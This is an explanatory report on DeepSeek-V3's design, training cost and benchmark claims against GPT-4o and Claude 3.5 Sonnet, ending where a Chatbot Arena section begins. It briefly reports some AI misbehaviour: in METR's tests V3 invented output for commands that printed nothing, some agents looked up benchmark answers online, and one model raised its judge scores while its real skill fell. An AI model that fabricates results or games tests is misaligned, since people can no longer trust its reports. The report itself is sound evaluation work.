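# DeepSeek-V3 and the claim that it matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

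## What DeepSeek-V3 is and how it was trained

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that learns to continue text and, after further training, to answer requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on December 26, 2024. DeepSeek reported that it outscored the other models that anyone could download and performed about as well as two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2024) wrote of "the gap between open and closed models narrowing".

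DeepSeek, an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer, put the model's files online without a description a day before the announcement. The programmer Simon Willison found 687.9 gigabytes of files in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*.

The names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each cover more than one release. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 as a single network for text, sound and images. DeepSeek compared V3 with that May version only on text, because V3 cannot process images or audio. DeepSeek listed such abilities as still to come. Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and replaced it in October with an upgrade under the same name. DeepSeek compared V3 with the stronger October release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the upgrade raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified,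 a test of fixing real software bugs, from 33.4% to 49.0%.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are closed models, which customers can use only through a service run by the developer or a licensed partner. V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the hardware can run the model, alter it or train it further. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) notes that DeepSeek did not release the training data for its models, so V3 is not fully open source. The original V3 license also forbids some uses, including military use, harming minors and generating false information, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*.

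### How text passes through the model

V3 processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and passes that list through 61 layers in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. In a dense model, such as Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through each layer's entire feed-forward network.

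V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its first three layers are dense, but in the other 58 DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 small ones, the "experts". One is a shared expert that processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and each token uses only eight of them. In each of those 58 layers the procedure runs as follows:

1. Every routed expert has a learned list of 7,168 numbers of its own. The layer multiplies this list entry by entry with the token's, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the expert's affinity score for that token, *s*.
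2. The layer adds to each score a bias, *b*, that belongs to the expert, and selects the eight experts with the highest *s* + *b*.
3. Those eight and the shared expert each process the token.
4. The layer combines the outputs, weighting each routed expert's contribution by its affinity score as a share of the eight selected scores. The bias plays no part in these weights.

Almost all of the model's bulk sits in the experts. Each has about 44 million parameters, so 257 experts in 58 layers make about 656 billion of V3's 671 billion. A single token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token needs bring the total to 37 billion, the model's active parameters. (Willison's note gives 685 billion for the download, because the files include a 14-billion-parameter add-on for predicting extra tokens.)

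DeepSeek-V3 selects experts afresh for every token in every layer, so one line of code may use several hundred different experts. Nobody assigns an expert a subject. Training leads some experts to handle more of one kind of text than another, but the division is seldom tidy. Mercer and colleagues loosely describe the experts as smaller specialized models, "one for maths, one for coding etc."

The bias in step 2 addresses an old problem with this design: without correction, the selection tends to favor a few experts. The rest learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle while the busy ones finish. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. This spreads the work more evenly but makes the model somewhat less accurate at predicting text.

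DeepSeek's alternative barely changes the loss. After each training step, the software checks how many tokens each expert received, then lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. For example, if an overloaded expert has an affinity of 0.62 and a bias of −0.03, and an underused one has 0.60 and +0.01, the underused expert gets the last of the eight places, by 0.61 to 0.59. Its output is still weighted according to its affinity of 0.60. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single passage of text.

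DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper from the company (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains that links between chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second on the H800, compared with 900 on the H100, and that links between servers are slower still. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would have to be sent across the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

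### Savings in memory, speed and precision

Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model is in use. To avoid repeating work, a language model keeps a record of every earlier token for its attention step, and with long texts this record can fill the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version, with 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number over 61 layers, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. A text of 128,000 tokens would therefore need about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama.

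During training, V3 learned to predict the token after next as well as the next one. This method, called multi-token prediction, gives the model more to learn from in each passage. In use, the module that predicts the extra token can propose a second token for the main model to check. These proposals are right 80% to 90% of the time, so the model generates text about 1.8 times as fast.

FP8 training stores many of the numbers in the calculation in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This halves the memory needed for the model's weights and lets the chips do arithmetic faster, but it risks rounding errors because 8 bits cannot represent very large and very small numbers together. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one extreme value distorts only the other numbers in its block, and kept the operations most sensitive to rounding in higher precision. In trials on two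 smaller models, Zhao and colleagues reported an accuracy loss below 0.25%.

### The stages of training

Pre-training took up nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek trained the model to predict what came next in 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with a larger share of mathematics and code than it had used for V2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, says that Meta chose a dense design over mixture-of-experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts for V3 and reported that it never had to go back to an earlier state and restart training from there.

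So far, V3 had trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek next extended its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, with a short round of training on longer texts for each extension. This produced the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which continues text but has not been trained to answer requests.

DeepSeek turned V3 into a chat model by fine-tuning it on 1.5 million requests paired with good answers. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. The examples in mathematics, programming and logic came from an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This step was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

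R1's answers were accurate but long-winded and badly formatted, so DeepSeek did not simply copy them into V3's training data. For each subject, it first trained a specialist model on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's, with R1's accompanied by instructions to reflect and verify. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to teach the specialist to check its answers as R1 did, even without those instructions. Finally, the specialist generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept the best to train V3. The company said this work raised V3's scores in mathematics and coding.

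DeepSeek used an early internal version of R1 to train V3's chat model. The published R1, which made the company famous, was released after V3, on January 20, 2025, and was built on V3's base model, V3-Base.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts toward what scores well. A program scored answers that could be checked definitively, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against tests. A second model, trained to judge answers, scored responses to open-ended requests. DeepSeek used its own method, group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. Answers that score above the average become more likely. Using the group average removes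 the need for another large network, which the more common approach uses to estimate how good an answer should be.

### The amount of computation

A simple formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training: 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data. For V3 that gives

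6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Llama 3.1 405B used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is also the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta's model therefore took about 11.5 times as much computation as V3. The formula leaves out part of the work of attention. Zhao and colleagues include it and arrive at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, which lowers the ratio to a little over 10.

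V3 also took far less chip time to train than Llama 3.1 405B. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, about an eleventh as many. Both companies got roughly 330 to 340 trillion operations a second out of each chip, so the difference came from V3 needing far fewer operations. The main reason is that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama uses 405 billion. DeepSeek's faster 8-bit arithmetic did not give it a much higher rate per chip than Meta, perhaps because moving tokens between experts used up the gain.

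### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek turned its chip hours into money by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The whole run works out to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At the same $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B's training would have cost about $62 million.

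The total became the best-known fact about V3 and the subject of a long dispute over what it meant for the price of advanced AI. DeepSeek had stated plainly that it covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the total is based on a rental rate for chips, it also excludes the salaries of the people who designed the model.

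Some of the work left out of DeepSeek's reported total can be identified. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training equal about two and a half hours on the full cluster, surely too little to have included training the internal R1 model whose answers V3 learned from. The total also leaves out the trials of a single technique, FP8 (8-bit) training. For the larger trial, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit precision. If that model had about 21 billion active parameters, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, each run used between 3% and 4% as much computation as V3's pre-training.

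## DeepSeek's own benchmark results

DeepSeek presented its evidence in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The main table gives each model 22 scores, 12 of which appear below, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The Codeforces score is the percentage of human competitors the model would beat, and the others are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

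| Test | What it asks for | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers in 57 academic and professional subjects | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice answers, with up to ten options | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level answers in physics, chemistry and biology | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA | Short answers about obscure facts | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
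| Chinese SimpleQA | The same kind of answers, in Chinese | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| FRAMES | Answers that require reasoning over long documents | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| MATH-500 | Solutions to 500 competition problems | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Solutions to 30 problems from a contest for strong US high-school students | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programs for recent contest problems, after written-out reasoning | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
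| Codeforces | Programs for contests on a popular website | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real bugs in open-source software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code for hard exercises in several programming languages | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 |

V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 rows and higher than Claude on 16. Its lead was largest in competition mathematics. On AIME 2024 it solved an average of about 12 of the 30 problems per run, compared with about five for Claude and three for GPT-4o. The three models scored almost the same on MMLU.

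Claude did better than V3 on graduate-level science questions and on fixing bugs in real software. It led by 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 44 of the test's 500 bugs, although DeepSeek described V3 as only "slightly below" Claude in engineering. Claude's 5.9-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, is less certain. That test has just 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and luck could explain part of the lead.

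GPT-4o scored highest on two benchmarks, SimpleQA and FRAMES. DeepSeek attributed V3's weak SimpleQA score to its decision to devote more of the training text to Chinese knowledge. V3 scored highest on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, which is consistent with that explanation.

Ten of DeepSeek-V3's 16 wins over Claude come from competition mathematics, short programming problems and Chinese-language tests, so a different selection of benchmarks would have produced a different count. Two more, on MMLU and a corrected version of it, are by 0.2 points each. DeepSeek treated gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties when it compared base models elsewhere in the report. It also warned that optimizing for a fixed set of benchmarks "may create a misleading impression of the model capabilities".

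### How DeepSeek ran the tests

DeepSeek tested GPT-4o and Claude through their APIs, which let customers' software use a closed model. For MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, it used prompts from *simple-evals*, a library OpenAI published to show how it obtained its own scores. For most other tests, it used the benchmark creators' default prompts. DeepSeek therefore had little room to word the prompts in V3's favor.

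DeepSeek limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, which is generous for an ordinary chat model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, reports that the May version of GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per answer on 366 competition problems. A reasoning model would have reached the limit far more often, and DeepSeek allowed R1 32,768 tokens.

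A language model's output is partly random, so the model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. DeepSeek ran the AIME 16 times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of this randomness on the score, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

The SWE-bench score depends heavily on the software around the model. Many developers use a scaffold, software that lets a model act as an agent by running commands and seeing the results. DeepSeek instead used Agentless, in which a fixed program takes the model through finding the faulty code, writing several possible repairs, and picking one. Every model followed the same steps, so the comparison was even, but it didn't test how well a model plans its own work. Claude's 50.8% is slightly above the 49.0% that Anthropic had reported from its own setup, so the method does not seem to have lowered Claude's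 score.

Aider-Polyglot also tests whether a model can write its changes in an exact format. V3 beat GPT-4o by 33.6 points there, but by only 6.8 points on Aider-Edit, another code-editing test from the same project. The Polyglot margin is therefore a poor guide to how much the two models differ in programming ability. Claude came first on Aider-Edit, with 84.2% to V3's 79.7%.

### Answers that another model judged

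Open-ended requests, such as writing an essay or explaining a bug, have no answer key, so DeepSeek used two tests in which a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers. The score is based on how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed reference model. On Arena-Hard, V3 scored 85.5, Claude 85.2 and GPT-4o 80.4. V3's lead was much larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 70.0, against 52.0 for Claude and 51.1 for GPT-4o.

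These results are weaker evidence than a solved equation or a program that passes its tests. The judge was older than all three models and could miss mistakes in their answers. Model judges also tend to favor longer answers, and the order of the two answers can sway them. AlpacaEval statistically corrects its score for length. DeepSeek took its own precautions when it later used V3 as a judge to prepare training data for R1. It asked for four verdicts on each pair of answers, randomized their order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths overall (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

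R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3-Base, shows how much presentation can affect a judge's scores. It scored 75.8% on GPQA-Diamond, far above V3, but only 24.7 on AlpacaEval. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Users would dislike that too, so the low AlpacaEval score reflects a real flaw, though not a lack of scientific knowledge.

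V3's training is another reason to discount its AlpacaEval lead. DeepSeek used V3's own votes on answers to open-ended questions as feedback, and reported that this significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations. In effect, V3 was trained to satisfy a model judge. This kind of training can go wrong. In a later DeepSeek experiment that Guo and colleagues describe, a model's scores from a learned judge kept rising while its results on Codeforces got worse. There is no evidence that this happened to V3, but its 18-point lead on AlpacaEval deserves less weight than its 12-point lead on MATH-500.

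### The choice of rivals

The only version of GPT-4o in DeepSeek's main table is the one from May 2024, although OpenAI had released newer versions in August and November. DeepSeek had access to the newer versions, since another table in the same report gives scores for all three on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. The May version scored 84.7, the August version 86.7 and the November version 84.6. V3 scored 87.0, which put it 2.3 points ahead of the May version but only 0.3 ahead of the August version.

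Across a broader set of benchmarks, the choice of GPT-4o version made little difference. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the May version a score of 128, *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives the August version 127, and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* gives the November version 129. On some tests the newest version did worse. Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a blog post that draws on OpenAI's published figures, reports that GPT-4o's MMLU score fell from 87.2 to 85.7 over six months, and that its GPQA score fell from 53.1 for an earlier version to 46.0. For Claude, DeepSeek chose the newest and strongest release, so the company does not appear to have sought out weak opponents.

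The absence of o1 matters more. OpenAI had released a preview of this reasoning model in September 2024, and a full version dates from December 17, nine days before V3 came out. DeepSeek disclosed the restriction, claiming the best mathematics results only among models that do not write a long chain of thought. It added that V3 beat o1-preview on MATH-500. But a reader who saw only the table could easily think GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model.

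Guo and colleagues later compared V3 with the December version of o1, taking o1's scores from OpenAI because o1's API was hard to use from mainland China. o1 scored higher than V3 on AIME 2024 (79.2% to 39.2%), GPQA-Diamond (75.7% to 59.1%), Aider-Polyglot (61.7% to 49.6%) and SimpleQA (47.0% to 24.9%). But V3 beat o1 on DROP, a reading test (91.6 to 90.2), and Claude beat o1 on SWE-bench Verified (50.8% to 48.9%).

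DeepSeek also left out Google's models. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind model from September 2024 at 70% and the May version of GPT-4o at 51%. Against that model, V3's lead in mathematics would probably have looked smaller. "Comparable to leading closed models" was therefore a fair description of V3 beside two widely used chat models, and an exaggeration if it meant everything the American companies were selling in December 2024. (Today's models are well beyond all of these: the best GPQA-Diamond score on Epoch AI's list is 97%.)

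### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. In the data section of the V3 report, DeepSeek described covering more languages and cutting redundant text, but did not mention removing test questions. It had filtered out test material for an earlier model, described in *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), by discarding any code file that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with the test data. Those tests included MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems.

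In September 2025, almost nine months after V3's release, Guo and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had applied a similar ten-word filter to V3's pre-training data. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They acknowledged that such a filter misses reworded questions, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. MMLU, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond all date from before 2024.

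V3's training text runs to July 2024, months after the AIME 2024, so DeepSeek could have collected web pages containing the exam's problems and solutions. Tests from after the cutoff are better evidence because V3 could not have memorized their solutions in pre-training. On one of these, the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, V3 scored 43.2%, Claude 13.1% and GPT-4o 10.8%.

Two later results from DeepSeek are less favorable to V3. On a 15-problem AIME exam from 2025, V3 solved 3.3 problems on average and GPT-4o solved 2.0. At their 2024 success rates, V3 would have solved 5.9 and GPT-4o 1.4. Fifteen problems are too few to tell whether contamination had raised V3's 2024 score or the new exam suited it less well. On LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems, V3 led Claude when DeepSeek tested problems from August to November 2024. When DeepSeek extended the period to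 January 2025, Claude moved ahead with 38.9%, compared with 36.2% for V3 and 32.9% for GPT-4o.

### What R1 added to the scores

Part of V3's strength in mathematics came from distilling R1. The V3 report describes a test of this method on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek trained one copy of that model on ordinary short solutions and another on solutions from specialist models that had learned from R1.

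The second copy scored 83.2% on MATH-500, up from 74.6%, and its average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. On LiveCodeBench, its score rose from 31.1% to 37.4%, with answers only 9% longer. Longer answers help because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. With more tokens, it can work in smaller steps and has a chance to catch mistakes before its final answer.

The first copy scored 74.6% on MATH-500, the same as GPT-4o, and distillation raised the model's score above Claude's 78.3% without new pre-training. DeepSeek did not report results for a version of V3 trained without R1's data, so the effect on V3 is unknown. If V3 gained as much as V2.5 did, distillation would account for 8.6 points of its 15.6-point lead over GPT-4o on MATH-500, and for 6.3 of 7.1 points on LiveCodeBench. V3's gain may have been smaller, since DeepSeek chose settings for it that kept its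 answers from growing too long. V3 was also strong in mathematics before distillation. Its base model scored 61.6% on the full MATH benchmark, compared with 49.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

The mathematics scores are a poor measure of general ability because they compare V3, a chat model that learned from a reasoning model, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, as far as is publicly known, did not. DeepSeek had concentrated the distillation on mathematics and coding, and V3 trailed Claude on graduate science, obscure facts and software repair. A chat model without such training could match V3 on most other work and still score far below it on the AIME.

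The opposing view is that a score counts however a model reached it. On this view, distillation is a training method like any other, and users have no reason to care where a model's skill came from. Discounting V3's scores for distillation could also penalize DeepSeek for its openness, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their own training recipes in comparable detail. V3's advantage also did not come only from using more words. Guo and colleagues report that when GPT-4o and Claude answered each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and the most common answer counted, GPT-4o rose from 9.3% to 13.4% and Claude from 16.0% to 26.7%. Both remained well below V3's 39.2% for a single attempt.

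That argument seems right for anyone choosing a model to do mathematics, except that longer answers cost more and take more time. It gives much less support to the claim that a $5.576 million training run was enough to match GPT-4o and Claude, because that sum doesn't cover the work of creating R1.

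## Independent tests of the model

Because V3's parameters were public, outsiders could run the model on other companies' servers and test it without DeepSeek's help. They repeated public benchmarks, looked for memorized answers, gave the model practical tasks and unfamiliar problems, and let users vote on its answers.

On March 24, 2025, DeepSeek released an update, V3-0324, that many testers also call DeepSeek V3, so a score published under that name after that date may belong to either model. The update was clearly stronger. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* lists 76% for it on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, against 65% for the December model.

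### Repeats of public benchmarks

Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* compares the December model with OpenAI's o1 and the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All scores are percentages except those in the last row.

| Test | Who ran it | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | o1 (Dec. 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 57 | 55 | 77 |
| MATH Level 5 | Epoch AI | 65 | 57 | 95 |
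| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | Epoch AI | 16 | 8 | 73 |
| Aider Polyglot | The Aider project | 48 | 52 | 62 |
| LiveBench (a mix of regularly renewed questions) | The LiveBench project | 60 | 59 | 76 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, from many benchmarks | 132 | 133 | 141 |

V3 and Claude score within four points of each other on GPQA Diamond, Aider Polyglot and LiveBench, which is too close to tell which is better. V3's eight-point lead on MATH Level 5 is more reliable because that test has over 1,300 problems. V3 also scores higher than the May GPT-4o, which scored 51% on MATH Level 5 and 128 on the index.

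These figures mostly confirm the scores DeepSeek reported for V3. V3 scores about two points lower than in DeepSeek's table on both GPQA and Aider Polyglot, while Claude scores ten points lower on GPQA and about seven points higher on Aider. These differences reverse the ranking on both tests, putting V3 ahead on GPQA and Claude ahead on Aider, so it remains unclear which model is better at either task.

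Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) also tested V3, in a comparison of 22 models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) averages five tests, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, conversation and olympiad mathematics, with at most 1,000 questions from each. V3 came third with 0.665 out of 1, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.679) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.674), both of which came out in February 2025. The October Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.653 and the November version of GPT-4o 0.634. (Those are the releases in the results table. The list of tested models names the June Claude and the August GPT-4o, so there is some doubt about the versions.)

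V3 had the highest score of the 22 models on WildBench, the conversation test. Three models judged the answers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there is no obvious reason those two would favor V3. On MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, V3 scored 68.8%, compared with 75.9% in DeepSeek's table. That put it below the August GPT-4o (71.2%) and the June Claude (73.3%), whereas DeepSeek had reported a lead over the May GPT-4o.

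The prompt may explain part of the drop. MMLU-Pro had no official prompt for the way Stanford CRFM wanted to ask the questions, so the team borrowed one from GPQA. Other models' scores also varied between testers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 55.3% in CRFM's test and 71.6% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. A difference of a few points between two models means little unless the same tester ran both in the same way.

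### The search for memorized answers

Repeating a public benchmark does nothing to rule out contamination. If V3 had learned the answers in training, it would score well for Epoch AI and Stanford too. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, looked for this problem directly in February 2025. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* compares three sets of questions:

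- the original GPQA Diamond, which is public;
- the same questions after o1 had paraphrased them;
- 18 held-out questions, which GPQA's creators had picked at random and never published.

A model that had merely memorized the public questions should do worse on the paraphrased and held-out ones. METR asked V3, GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question four times. V3 scored about the same on the paraphrases as on the originals, and around 10% better on the held-out questions. It scored close to Claude and above GPT-4o on all three sets. METR concluded that contamination was unlikely to have affected V3's GPQA score, and that this made contamination less likely to have affected DeepSeek's other scores.

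Eighteen questions are very few, however. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 18) ≈ 0.115,

or between 11 and 12 percentage points. Asking each question four times evens out the model's own randomness, but does nothing about the luck of which 18 questions were in the set. The 95% range is therefore about 23 points either way, and a rise of 10 points is well within it. The other models improved on the held-out questions too, which suggests that these were simply easier. If so, V3's net change was roughly zero, with a margin wide enough to hide a moderate amount of memorization. The check does make it hard to believe that V3 was reciting answers wholesale.

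The paraphrase test used many more questions, and it catches a model that depends on their exact wording. But it might miss a model that had trained on several rewordings of a question, because that model could still recognize a new one. DeepSeek's filter would have let such rewordings through.

METR checked only GPQA, on which DeepSeek had never claimed to beat Claude. The best outside evidence on competition mathematics, where V3's reported leads were largest, is indirect. V3 scored 16% on the OTIS mock exam, far below its 39.2% on the real AIME 2024, but Claude's score also halved, from 16.0% to 8%. If V3's AIME result had come mainly from memorized solutions, its lead over Claude should have shrunk sharply, but V3 still solved twice as many problems. The comparison is rough because the exam is short and V3 may have seen some of the mock problems too.

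ForecastBench tests models on predictions of events that have not happened yet, so their training data cannot contain the answers. Epoch AI lists scores of 62.2 for V3 and 62.8 for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best model so far has scored 66.6.

### Practical tasks and unfamiliar problems

METR was mainly interested in V3 as an agent. It gave the model 83 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, AI research and the skills a program would need to copy itself to other machines. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and eight hours each, and most were private. METR ran V3 through another company's service so that DeepSeek would not receive the tasks.

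V3 worked inside a scaffold called Triframe. At every step, the model wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three based on the plan and three written without it. It then rated each command twice, and the software executed the one with the highest average rating. Each run was limited to two million tokens and ten hours.

METR summarized the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes, level with the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the October release and o1, and well above GPT-4o.

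V3 did worse on RE-Bench, a set of difficult machine-learning research problems. With eight hours per problem, it performed about as well as a human expert at the 24th percentile. Those eight hours were split into 16 separate half-hour attempts, and only the best one counted. METR's summary describes V3 as "very slightly better than GPT-4o", but its results section puts V3 below GPT-4o. Both passages place V3 clearly behind o1 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RE-Bench therefore doesn't support the view that V3 had overtaken GPT-4o, though the other tasks do.

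METR's staff reported that V3 sometimes repeated the same action over and over, invented the output of commands that had printed nothing, or misjudged which of two decimal numbers was larger and so misread its own scores. V3 also did not work well with a scaffold that suited most leading models, and switching to Triframe, a more complex scaffold, improved its results significantly.

METR suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 as a chatbot and hardly at all as an agent. It speculated in one place that further tuning would not change the results much, but said in another that basic training for agent work could raise V3's abilities significantly. METR had also spent less time adapting its software to V3 than to other models. Its result for V3 is therefore closer to a lower bound on ability than its results for Claude and o1.

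In June 2025, METR tested the December model again on a different collection of tasks, which included many very short ones. These are the estimates from that round:

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 | 4.4–18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 9.3–35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 | 8.8–34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | 29.0 | 13.0–58.4 |
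| o1 (Dec. 2024) | 39.2 | 17.8–82.2 |

V3's estimate fell from about 30 minutes to 18.5. The June Claude, which had been level with V3, also fell, so the new collection of tasks is probably the cause. The order of the models stayed the same. The ranges overlap a lot, mostly because a different choice of tasks would have moved every model's estimate. Since all the models were tested on similar tasks, their order is more reliable than it would seem from the ranges.

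Epoch AI now lists time horizons of 18 minutes 28 seconds for V3 and 20 minutes 31 seconds for the October Claude, but the small gap is probably an artifact of how the estimates were updated. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* states that the numbers come directly from METR, which has since changed its method. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 but re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. The estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also records a correction to the curve-fitting in March 2026. V3's number on Epoch AI's page matches the June 2025 estimate to the second, while Claude's doesn't, so the page seems to mix an old estimate with a revised one. The like-for-like comparison is 18.5 minutes for V3 and 29 minutes for Claude.

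The largest gap between V3 and Claude is on SimpleBench, which asks short questions about everyday situations, worded so that an obvious line of reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Its creators keep most of the questions private. V3 scored 19%, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41% and o1 40%. The test involves no commands or software, so a lack of agent training can't explain the gap between V3 and Claude.

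Researchers at Princeton University run another large comparison of agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including "DeepSeek V3", on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The results don't show how V3 compares with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the researchers tested neither. The results also appear to be for the later V3, since the leaderboard first listed them under *DeepSeek V3* and now lists most of the same runs under *DeepSeek V3 (March 2025)*.

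The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the scores of a model closely related to DeepSeek-V3. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, that model fixed 24% of the bugs with a task-specific scaffold and 10% with a general-purpose one. On a test of airline customer service, the figures were 44% and 18%.

Kapoor and colleagues also found contamination unrelated to training. One of their scaffolds for the airline test leaked data, so they discarded its results, including a 34% score for V3. On other tests, some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. The team also warned that companies hosting a model may serve different compressed versions of it under one name. This is a particular risk for open-weight models such as V3, and METR used a go-between, OpenRouter, in its June 2025 tests. If V3 was running in a degraded form, its real time horizon would be longer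 than METR measured.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

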